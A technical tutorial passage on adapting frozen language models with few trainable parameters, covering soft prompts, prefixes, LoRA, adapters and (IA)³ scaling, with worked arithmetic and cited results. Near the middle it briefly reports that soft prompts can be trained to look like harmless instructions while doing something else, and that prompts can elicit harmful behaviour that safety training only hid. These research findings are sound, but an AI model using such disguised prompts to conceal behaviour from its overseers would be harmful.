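# Adapting large pretrained models by training few parameters: soft prompts, control vectors and generated adapters

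## Where small trainable parts can be attached to a frozen model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set during a long and expensive first stage of training called pretraining. Adapting the model means making it do something more specific, such as sorting customer complaints or answering in a company's house style. The direct method is full fine-tuning, which trains the model further and updates all of its weights. Since about 2019, researchers have developed cheaper methods, usually called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. These methods keep the pretrained weights fixed, which makes the model a *frozen model*, and train only a *small module*, a set of added numbers that is tiny compared with the model.

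Small modules differ mainly in where they enter the model's computation, so it helps to follow that computation once from start to finish.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Every count below is for a transformer with 32 layers, a hidden width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336. These are the dimensions of Meta's 8B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the same dimensions and 8.03 billion parameters for the model's successor, Llama 3.1 8B.

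Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. From then on every token has a running vector of that width, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer has two blocks, and in the arrangement that Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call pre-norm, they act on the stream x one after the other:

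x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(norm(x))

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before the block uses it.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and averages the values with those weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, has the formula:

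Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of one key. Suppose the text is "the capital of France is". If the query at "is" matches the key at "France", then the value at "France" flows into the vector at "is", where later layers can use it. The example model runs 32 such operations, or heads, side by side in each layer, each 128 numbers wide. Every four heads share one set of keys and values, which leaves eight sets and a key and value width of 8 × 128 = 1,024. A fourth matrix maps the combined result back to the width of the stream.

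The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 4,096 to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 4,096. After the last layer, a matrix turns each token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Most of the weights are in the feed-forward blocks. In this model family, each layer's feed-forward block has three matrices with about 176 million parameters in total, compared with 42 million for attention. Over 32 layers, the feed-forward and attention blocks together have 6.98 billion parameters. The embedding table and the final matrix contain the other 1.05 billion.

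### What full fine-tuning costs

Training runs examples through the model, measures the error (the loss), and works backwards to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight it updates.

By the accounting in *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, training takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weight together with Adam's two averages. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure. A model of 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs 120 GB before it processes any tokens, and the example model needs about 128 GB. Holding the example model's weights to run it takes only 16 GB. In practice, full fine-tuning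 usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as generating text from the same model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of storage, because each task produces a complete new model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would fill about 35 TB, while one frozen copy with a hundred of their small modules fills 354 GB. Separate models are also harder to serve, because each takes up its own chip memory and requests for different models cannot be batched together. A server with one frozen model can keep many small modules in memory and answer requests for all of them in the same batch.

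### What a small module does not save

When the model is frozen, only the parameters being trained take up 16 bytes each. A module of 3.4 million parameters therefore adds about 55 MB to the 16 GB of frozen weights. Hu and colleagues cut training memory for GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

Training a module a thousandth the size of the model still takes more than half the computation of training the whole model. The loss is computed at the top of the network, and a parameter near the bottom affects it through all the layers in between, so the gradient has to pass back through those layers even though they are frozen.

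Thinking Machines count the operations for a single weight matrix with N rows and N columns. It takes N² multiplications to run the forward pass, N² more to pass the gradient down to the layer below, and another N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. Freezing the matrix removes only the last of these steps, so training a small module takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser formula that shows almost no saving, but it counts weight gradients that a frozen matrix doesn't need, so the two-thirds figure is better. On GPT-3, measured throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip. This cut the time per token by about a quarter, a little less than the two-thirds figure implies.

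Activations, the intermediate results that training must keep for the backward pass, still take up memory, and can take more than everything else. In *ZeRO*'s example, a model of 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer, but about 60 GB for the activations of 32 sequences of a thousand tokens. Recomputing activations instead of storing them reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB, but requires a third more computation. Freezing the weights saves less, at most roughly half of the activation memory. *LST* (2022) divides the stored quantities into those needed to compute the weight gradients and those the chain rule needs to carry the gradient to lower layers. The two groups are about equal in size, and a frozen model can drop only the first.

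*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) compares 28 methods in a table, and only three of them reduce the resources needed for the backward pass. One is ladder side-tuning, introduced in *LST*. It puts the trainable part in a small separate network that takes in the frozen model's activations and produces the output itself, so no gradient enters the frozen model. Zheng and colleagues found that this halved peak memory compared with QLoRA, a common method that also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each. They could train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 12 GB consumer graphics card. Accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems was 68.9%, against 70.4% for QLoRA, a difference within the spread between runs.

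### The places of attachment

A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors placed before the input as if they were word embeddings. Gradient descent sets their values directly, so they don't have to match any real word. Nothing inside the model changes, but the vectors take up positions that the user's text could have filled.

**In the keys and values.** A prefix does something similar inside every attention block. It puts trained keys P_k and trained values P_v in front of the ones that the model computes from the text, so real tokens can attend to positions where there is no text. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rearranged the attention formula to show what this amounts to. If h is the original output of a head for some token, the new output is

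h ← (1 − λ) h + λ Δh

where Δh is the result of attending to the prefix alone and λ is the share of the token's attention that the prefix attracts. Within a layer, then, a prefix cannot change how a token divides the rest of its attention among the real words. It dilutes the old output and mixes in some combination of the trained values.

A trainable scaling vector can adjust a layer's existing activations without changing the sequence. It multiplies them element by element, turning some up and others down. (IA)³ has three of these vectors per layer: one for the keys, one for the values, and one for the 14,336 activations in the middle of the feed-forward block. Every entry starts at one, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

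A steering vector v can be added to the residual stream, x ← x + cv, where the number c sets its strength. Every later layer takes its input from the stream, so adding the vector at one layer can affect all the layers after it. Some steering vectors are trained. Others are computed by comparing the model's activations on contrasting examples, which needs no backward pass and so avoids the overhead described in the previous section.

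**Between blocks.** The bottleneck adapter is the oldest of these designs for language models. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted a small two-layer network after each attention block and each feed-forward block, just before the block's output joins the stream. In the notation of He and colleagues,

h ← h + f(h W_down) W_up

In an adapter, W_down shrinks the block's output h from width d to a much smaller width m, f applies a nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to width d. Including biases, an adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. Both matrices start near zero, so the adapter initially passes h through almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues saw training fail when the initial adapter changed h too much. They tested the design on BERT, a 330-million-parameter language model, using nine scores from a standard suite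 of language tasks. Adapters averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Covering all nine required 1.3 times BERT's parameters in total with adapters and nine times with full fine-tuning.

Adapters of this design slow the model down, because it has to finish computing each one before it can go on. When Hu and colleagues timed a version of GPT-2 on one short input at a time, the adapters raised the time for a forward pass from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds, an increase of 30%. The slowdown was 8% with 16 longer inputs at once, which keep the chip busier.

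**On the weight matrices.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids the delay by changing the weights themselves, or rather by training a compact description of the change. For a frozen matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, often 8 or 16, and it limits which changes BA can express. The constant α sets the scale of the change, and dividing it by r lets a developer try another rank without retuning everything else. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model is unaltered when training begins. After training, a developer can compute W′ once and store it in place of W. The model then runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtracting the scaled product restores W. However, requests for different tasks then need different weights,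 so they can't share a batch. Serving many tasks together requires keeping B and A separate, which adds some computation.

These modules are trained on the task, except for some steering vectors, which are computed from contrasting examples. A module's weights can also come from a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network or module. Given a task label, a description or a document, a hypernetwork can generate an adapter, which attaches to the frozen model like any other.

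### Parameter counts for the example model

The table takes a typical size for each module and gives its share of the 8.03 billion parameters.

| Small module | Calculation | Parameters | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 | 0.001% |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 32 layers × 20 × (1,024 + 1,024) | 1,310,720 | 0.016% |
| (IA)³ scaling vectors | 32 × (1,024 + 1,024 + 14,336) | 524,288 | 0.0065% |
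| One steering vector | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Bottleneck adapters, m = 64 | 32 × 2 × (2 × 64 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 64) | 33,820,672 | 0.42% |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices | 32 × 8 × [(4,096 + 4,096) + (4,096 + 1,024)] | 3,407,872 | 0.042% |

Published parameter counts need careful comparison because the same method name can cover different arrangements. Xiao and Zhu place the prefix vectors in each layer's input, at the full width of 4,096, which would double the prefix's parameter count to 2,621,440. Rank-8 LoRA has 20,971,520 trainable parameters when it is applied to all seven matrices in every layer instead of two. Lialin and colleagues found that the number of trainable parameters a paper reports often differs considerably from the actual number.

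A module with fewer parameters can take more compute to run. The soft prompt has about a fortieth of the LoRA module's parameters, but it makes every input 20 positions longer, while the LoRA module adds no computation once it is merged into the model's weights.

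## Training a soft prompt

A soft prompt is the simplest small module to train, because it changes only the model's input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the standard procedure, prompt tuning, using T5, a family of Google models with 77 million to 11 billion parameters. T5 processes the input text in one stack of layers and produces the answer in another. The example model does both in a single stack, but the procedure is the same.

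### The procedure

Every task must have text as its input and output. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the input X is the passage with the question, and the target Y is the correct label written as text.

1. Create a matrix P with p rows, each as wide as one of the model's word embeddings. With p = 100 and a width of 4,096, which the example model shares with the largest T5, P has 409,600 entries.
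2. Choose starting values. By default, Lester and colleagues copied the embeddings of the task's labels into some of the rows and the embeddings of randomly chosen common words into the others.
3. Look up the embeddings of the n input tokens, E(X), and stack P on top of them. The model now receives p + n rows and processes them all as if they were words.
4. Run the frozen model and compute the loss, −log Pr(Y | P, E(X)). The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.
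5. Pass the gradient back through the frozen layers and use it to update P, leaving everything else alone.
6. Repeat for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each at a constant learning rate of 0.3, and keep the version of P that scores best on validation data.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the trained numbers. A value of 0.3 is very high; the same team used 0.001 to fully fine-tune T5. They chose their settings after 40 trial runs, with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.5.

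Training a prompt this small still takes a while, since every step runs the whole model forwards and backwards. On BoolQ, a set of about 9,400 yes-or-no questions, a 100-vector prompt for the largest T5 took just under four hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips to get within 1% of its final score. A single-vector prompt took about 21 minutes.

### Results on T5

T5 is long out of date, but experiments on it show which settings matter and when. Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning at each T5 model size on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. It scored well below full fine-tuning on the smaller models but caught up at 11 billion parameters. At that size it matched even a model fully fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, with less than a twenty-thousandth of the task-specific parameters. In *Residual Prompt Tuning*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) report that prompt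 tuning with 100 vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 13.1 points at 220 million parameters and 7.8 points at 770 million.

Larger models were also less sensitive to prompt length and initialization. Most sizes of T5 needed about 20 vectors to do well and gained little from more, but the 11-billion-parameter model did well with only one. Using more than 100 vectors slightly hurt the larger models. Starting from random numbers instead of word embeddings lowered the smaller models' scores by many points but didn't lower the largest model's.

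Soft prompts failed outright on T5 models that had only their original pretraining. That pretraining used a task called span corruption, in which the model fills in numbered blanks. For example, given "the train [1] leaves [2]", the model might have to produce "[1] to Leeds [2] at noon". Such a model has never been trained on text without blanks, and every output it was trained to produce begins with a blank's number. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency by changing the weights that produce the output, but a soft prompt has to counteract it while those weights stay fixed.

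With soft prompts, the three middle sizes of T5 never produced a valid label on many tasks and scored 0%. They copied pieces of the input or gave an empty answer, consistently across repeated runs. The smallest and largest models did work. Training T5 for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text, about a tenth of the length of its original pretraining, made all five sizes work reliably. Each model needs this extra training only once. Models pretrained to predict the next token don't have this problem.

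Lester and colleagues also suggested that freezing the model would make it more robust, because a soft prompt has less capacity to memorise quirks of the training data. They trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six other question sets without further training. On TextbookQA, which is based on school textbooks, prompt tuning reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 66.8, compared with 54.3 for full fine-tuning. On DROP, which like SQuAD draws on Wikipedia, prompt tuning was 1.8 points worse, and across the five sets other than TextbookQA it was 0.1 points worse on average. This test is therefore weak evidence for general robustness. In a second test, on transfer between two paraphrase-recognition datasets, prompt tuning was about three points better in one direction and roughly equal in the other.

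Soft prompts make it easy to combine several solutions to the same task. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts per task from different starting points and took a majority vote. The vote scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 90.5 for the average single prompt and 91.0 for the best one. A server can run all five prompts on a question in one batch, which takes about five times the computation of running one. Five fully fine-tuned copies of the largest T5 would fill 210 GiB, while the five prompts for a task contain about 2 million parameters in total.

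### Prefix tuning

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had published a more powerful version a few months earlier. Their prefix supplies trained keys and values in every layer, so it affects each layer directly rather than only through the input. This made a large difference when they used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 345 million parameters, to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. A prefix of about 250,000 numbers scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text, while full fine-tuning scored 68.2. Training only the input embeddings, which is essentially prompt tuning, scored 62.2 at best.

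The prefix did worse on summarising news articles, where the inputs are about 17 times longer. On ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, a prefix with 0.1% of the model's parameters scored 35.05 and one with 2% scored 36.05, while full fine-tuning scored 37.25. Prefixes did best when data was scarce, beating full fine-tuning on the table task by an average of 2.9 BLEU points with 50 to 500 training examples.

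Training the prefix directly turned out to be unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang therefore trained it indirectly. Each prefix position i has a shorter vector P′ᵢ, of 512 numbers for the table tasks, and a feed-forward network shared by all positions expands it into the keys and values for every layer:

Pᵢ = MLP(P′ᵢ)

Training updates both the short vectors and the network. Afterwards, the developer saves only the output P and discards the network. This technique, called reparameterisation, adds many parameters during training. In the example model, one prefix position has 65,536 numbers, so even a single matrix that expands 512 numbers to that length has 33.6 million weights, compared with 1.3 million numbers in a finished 20-position prefix.

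Passing the trained vectors through an MLP doesn't carry over directly to soft prompts. Razdaibiedina and colleagues tried it on a 770-million-parameter T5 with ten vectors, and the average SuperGLUE score fell from 68.7 to 61.2. Their own version, which adds the original vector to the MLP's output, P′ = P + MLP(P), scored 71.4. The MLP then has to produce only a correction to the original vector.

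The best prompt length depends on the task. Li and Liang's scores peaked at about 10 positions for table descriptions and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling while test scores dropped slightly, which usually indicates overfitting.

### What a prefix can change

The previous section gave the formula for a prefix's effect on an attention head. It follows from the softmax function in a few lines. Take one token with query q. Its score for input token j is sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d_k, and with Z as the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the input tokens, the attention weights and the output are

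aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Z,  h = Σ aⱼvⱼ

Now add one prefix position with a trained key, whose score is s₀, and a trained value v₀. The weights still have to sum to one, so the denominator grows from Z to exp(s₀) + Z. Let λ be the prefix's share:

λ = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Z)

The new weight of input token j is exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + Z), which equals (1 − λ)aⱼ. Summing over all positions gives the new output:

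h′ = (1 − λ)h + λv₀

He et al. derived this to show how close a prefix is to a bottleneck adapter. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies the limitation it implies. The factor (1 − λ) is the same for every input token, so the ratios between the tokens' attention weights stay fixed.

For example, in the text about the capital of France, suppose the head attends from "is" to three tokens, with exp(sⱼ) equal to 3 for "capital", 6 for "France" and 1 for "is" itself. Their values are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the trained value v₀ is (−1, 2).

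| | Prefix | "capital" | "France" | "is" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | (0.70, 0.40) |
| Prefix with exp(s₀) = 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | (−0.15, 1.20) |
| Prefix with exp(s₀) = 90 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | (−0.83, 1.84) |

The output can change a lot, but "France" always gets twice the weight of "capital". No trained key and value could make this head attend mostly to "capital", even if a task needed it. A low-rank adapter on the query or key matrix could, because it changes the scores of the two words.

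A longer prefix replaces v₀ with a weighted average of several trained values, so p positions can move the output in up to p directions. Petrov and colleagues found that the split of attention among the positions of trained prefixes stayed nearly constant across inputs, so the direction of the change hardly varied. They suspect that this happens because each prefix vector has to both attract attention and set the direction of the change, and the two requirements conflict.

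The limit on ratios applies within one layer. In the next layer, the tokens' vectors already contain some of v₀, which changes the scores there. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. If tᵢ is the first layer's original output at token i and H is the fixed matrix that the second layer uses to compare tokens, the new score between tokens i and j is proportional to

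(1−λᵢ)(1−λⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + λⱼ(1−λᵢ) tᵢᵀHv₀ + λᵢ(1−λⱼ) v₀ᵀHtⱼ + λᵢλⱼ v₀ᵀHv₀

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The third depends on the content of token j, so a prefix could, for instance, raise the scores of all the numbers in a text. But a prefix can't add a new way of comparing tokens i and j, because that would require changing H.

All of this also applies to soft prompts, at least in a model like the example one, where no position attends to later ones. The prompt's own vectors therefore don't depend on the user's text. This makes a soft prompt equivalent to a prefix whose deeper keys and values come from the frozen model instead of from training, so it can't do anything that a prefix can't.

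### Selecting skills and learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits in practice by training tiny transformers from scratch. One model, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-position prefix got 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and descending order requires the opposite attention ratios.

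Another model had learned four tasks in pretraining: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Since nothing in the input showed which task to do, it got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-position prefix was enough to make it do any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. The model seems to work on all four tasks in parallel, and the prefix shifts the activations towards one of the results.

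Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model with the same four tasks, a 12-position prefix reached 93% on a task the model had never seen, sorting and then adding one. It reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. The small number of parameters doesn't explain this failure, because in a 4-layer version, a rank-1 LoRA module with the same number of parameters reached 92% on the counting task, while the prefix again failed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related theorem that, for a single-layer transformer, there are datasets that prompt tuning cannot make the model memorise. The proof uses two examples that share a token, which links the outputs the model can give for them.

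*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) finds a similar limit with a different approach. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities for the tasks it might be facing and narrows the range as it processes more text. A prompt then acts as artificial evidence, and enough of it can concentrate the probability on any single task that pretraining covered. It can't do this for a substantially new task, and in many cases it also can't split the probability between two tasks.

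One experiment pretrained small networks to predict coin flips, with every possible bias equally likely. A six-vector soft prompt then made a transformer predict optimally for a coin that comes up heads 20% of the time, and it worked better than any prompt made of six actual flips. But no soft prompt could do the same for a coin equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. That requires a probability distribution over biases with two peaks, and every sequence of flips leads to a distribution with only one. Tuning the weights could solve this case.

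A soft prompt can have effects that no real text has. Genewein and colleagues used one to make untrained transformers predict coin flips well. Petrov and colleagues proved that, with suitably constructed weights, a single trained vector can make a transformer produce any output sequence. In LLaMA-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, they found over 46,000 different ten-token continuations by varying one input vector, compared with about 24,000 from trying all 32,000 real tokens. A vector can therefore hold plenty of information, but its effect is limited by what the frozen weights do with it, and nobody has a list of the skills a large model already has.

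I expect this boundary to matter less as pretraining covers more tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefix tuning should have become more popular for this reason.

Prefix tuning has become rare, and one study found that it consistently performed worse than LoRA on three benchmarks with a similar number of parameters. In deep models, prefixes changed the attention patterns considerably and still performed badly. This fits the two-layer calculation above, but it means that fixed attention ratios, the usual explanation, can't be the whole problem.

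Wang and colleagues blame the competition between prefix and text inside the softmax. In the example above, a prefix with exp(s₀) = 10 took half of the attention. If the text were longer and Z rose from 10 to 100, the same prefix would get about 9%. Making the prefix stronger or longer helps with long inputs but makes it dominate short ones. They instead take the trained part out of the softmax and add its output separately, so its influence no longer depends on the length of the text. In tests with few training examples, this method scored an average of 29.4 points higher than ordinary prefix tuning.

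Petrov and colleagues argue that if a prompt can only bring out skills a model already has, then a prompt that brings out harmful behaviour shows that safety training hid the behaviour without removing it. A prompt's failure to bring out a skill is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the prompt may just have been trained badly.

### How training fails

Training often goes badly. Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained 100-vector prompts on a 770-million-parameter T5 at learning rates from 0.001 to 10. Some tasks did best at low rates, some did best at high rates, and some did well at only one particular rate. With their residual version, the average score varied by less than 2 points across learning rates from 0.01 to 10. Starting values matter most when data is scarce. On a task with 250 training examples, an ordinary soft prompt scored 4.5 points lower when it started from random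 values than when it started from word embeddings. Li and Liang saw the same effect with prefixes, which did better when started from even irrelevant words such as "elephant" than from random numbers.

Published results on one model have also been hard to reproduce on another. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used the original T5 because several groups had found prompt tuning less stable and less accurate on version 1.1, which was used to get the good results of 2021.

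When training is unstable, validation scores jump between checkpoints or between random seeds, so the best checkpoint's score is partly luck. Lester and colleagues chose checkpoints on the same development sets on which they reported scores, and three of the eight sets have only 56 to 104 examples. On the smallest, one answer changes the score by 1.8 points. A separate test set and several seeds guard against this problem. Looking at the raw outputs also helps, since a score far below chance usually means that the model isn't producing valid labels.

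Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does In-Context Learning Help Prompt Tuning?*, found that adding a worked example in ordinary text to a soft prompt reduced the variance of the results on all five of their text generation tasks. It improved the scores only when the example resembled the input.

A soft prompt of a hundred vectors adds little to the length of a long document but triples the length of a 50-token request. A server can compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them. Storing them takes about 13 MB in a model like the example one, at two bytes per number. Every later token still has to attend to the hundred extra positions.

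*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) still lists slow convergence and dependence on the starting values and learning rate among the method's problems. Much recent work tries to fix these problems by starting from a prompt already trained on a similar task, writing the prompt matrix as a product of two thin matrices, or training several short prompts and a small router that picks one for each input. For a plain soft prompt, the evidence favours starting from words related to the task, using 20 to 100 vectors, and trying a wide range of learning rates before concluding that the method doesn't work.

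### Reading a soft prompt

Because a soft prompt's vectors take the place of word embeddings, Lester and colleagues tried to interpret them by looking up the vocabulary embeddings closest to each trained vector. The neighbours of a trained vector formed tight groups of similar words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while those of random vectors did not. Task labels often appeared among the neighbours, even when the prompt had been initialised randomly. Prompts for BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, had many neighbours like "science" and "technology". However, the words made little sense when read in sequence.

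Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little such a reading can guarantee. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = task loss + γ × distance between the prompt and a chosen text

The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. With γ = 0.01, the prompts' nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly on four of the tasks, and accuracy fell only slightly. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. The worst case was classifying questions by type, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and the match was 86%. The mismatch was easier to produce with larger models and longer prompts, and hard to produce with only four vectors.

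These two findings are compatible. Lester and colleagues trained only for the task, and the vectors ended up near related words. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts and found them in every case they tried, because the space around each word's embedding has room for many vectors with different effects. The nearest words can therefore give a hint about a prompt you trained yourself, but they can't show that somebody else's prompt is safe, since that person could make a harmful prompt read like a harmless instruction. Checking such a prompt requires testing what the model does with it in place.

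More recent work has looked at the shape of the whole prompt instead of its nearest words. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the vectors as a cloud of points and measures the distances at which neighbouring clusters merge. On school mathematics problems, the average merging distance had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. The vectors start close together and move during training, so part of this correlation may reflect how far training has progressed. The measure also carries no information about the task, so prompts for opposite tasks could have the same shape.

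## Scaling keys, values and feed-forward activations

Scaling vectors only strengthen or weaken existing activations, so unlike soft prompts and prefixes, they don't draw attention away from the text. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, (IA)³, short for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations".

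Liu and colleagues wanted to replace in-context learning, in which the user puts worked examples in the model's input and trains nothing. In-context learning lets one model switch between tasks immediately, but the model has to process the examples along with each question, and the examples' wording and order can change its accuracy unpredictably. A replacement had to learn from a few dozen examples, add few parameters, and let requests for different tasks share a batch. Soft prompts allow shared batches, but Liu and colleagues couldn't train them to a reasonable accuracy.

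### The three vectors

With l_k, l_v and l_ff as a layer's vectors for the keys, the values and the inner feed-forward activations, and ⊙ for element-wise multiplication, the two blocks become

Attention: softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ K)ᵀ / √d_k)(l_v ⊙ V)

FeedForward: (l_ff ⊙ γ(xW₁))W₂

where γ is the nonlinear function, W₁ expands the token's vector and W₂ projects it back. The same three vectors apply to every token. The software library of Hugging Face, an AI company, applies l_ff to the input of the feed-forward matrix it is attached to. In the example model, that should be the last of the three feed-forward matrices.

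In the example model, the three vectors together have 16,384 numbers per layer, four times the model's width. *PEFT-Ref* (Sabry and Belz, 2023) gives six times the width, which is right for older models whose keys and values are as wide as the model and whose feed-forward block is four times as wide.

Scaling the keys can change the ratios between attention weights, which a prefix can't do. In the earlier example about the capital of France, exp(sⱼ) was 3 for "capital", 6 for "France" and 1 for "is". Suppose the keys have two features, and the score of "capital" comes entirely from the first and that of "France" from the second. Setting l_k = (2, 0.5) doubles the first score and halves the second, so the exponentials become 3² = 9, √6 ≈ 2.45 and 1. The attention weights change from 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 to 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. However, each feature of the query is still multiplied only by the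 matching feature of the key. Multiplying the query's first feature by the key's second requires changing the query or key matrix, for example with a low-rank adapter.

For the feed-forward block, it helps to use a decomposition from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*. The block's output is a sum over its inner units, Σ aⱼwⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼ is the fixed vector that the unit contributes. (IA)³ changes the sum to Σ lⱼaⱼwⱼ. Here is a made-up block with three units, processing a customer complaint:

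| Unit responds to | aⱼ | wⱼ | lⱼ | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Angry wording | 1 | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Legal threats | 0 | (1, 1) | 5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Total | | | | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

The vector has suppressed product names and amplified anger, which might help to sort complaints by urgency. The third unit's activation is zero on this message, so it stays zero whatever its factor. The message also provides no training signal for that factor, because the gradient for lⱼ is aⱼ(wⱼ · g), where g is the gradient at the block's output, and this is zero when aⱼ is zero.

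Scaling therefore can't change which inputs a unit responds to or which vector it contributes, so the layer gets no new directions to write in. This limit is weak for a single token, because the example model has 14,336 units writing into 4,096 dimensions, and if enough of them are active, some set of factors would give almost any output. But the same factors have to work for every token of every input. If a task depends on a distinction that none of the layer's units make, scaling them can't create it.

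On simple tasks, an even cruder kind of scaling is enough. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained a single multiplier for each whole activation vector, which can only strengthen, weaken or reverse it. In one task, they gave GPT-2 a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then asked for the capital. The multipliers switched the model between the two answers about as effectively as trained steering vectors did. The steering vectors fitted the training prompts better but lost more accuracy on new ones. For a 19-token prompt and one location per layer of the largest GPT-2, they also need about 1.46 million parameters, compared with 912 for the multipliers.

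### Merging the vectors and mixing tasks

A developer who needs only one task can build the vectors into the weights. Doubling one output of a matrix is the same as doubling the column that produces it, so with diag(l) as the matrix that has l on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

l_k ⊙ (xW_K) = x(W_K diag(l_k))

The scaling vector for the values can be merged into the weights in the same way. The feed-forward vector l_ff can be merged into the rows of the next matrix, W₂, because (l_ff ⊙ a)W₂ = a(diag(l_ff)W₂), although Lialin and colleagues write that it can't be merged and always leaves some overhead. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original.

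To serve several tasks at once, the developer keeps the vectors separate. All requests in a batch go through the same large matrices, and the model then multiplies each request's activations by the vectors for its task. For the example model, this takes 524,288 extra multiplications per token, less than 0.01% of the total, but the measured slowdown is much larger. When Lialin and colleagues left the vectors unmerged in three sizes of T5, the models processed only 66% to 76% as many tokens per second, probably because many small operations use a chip inefficiently.

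### The T-Few recipe

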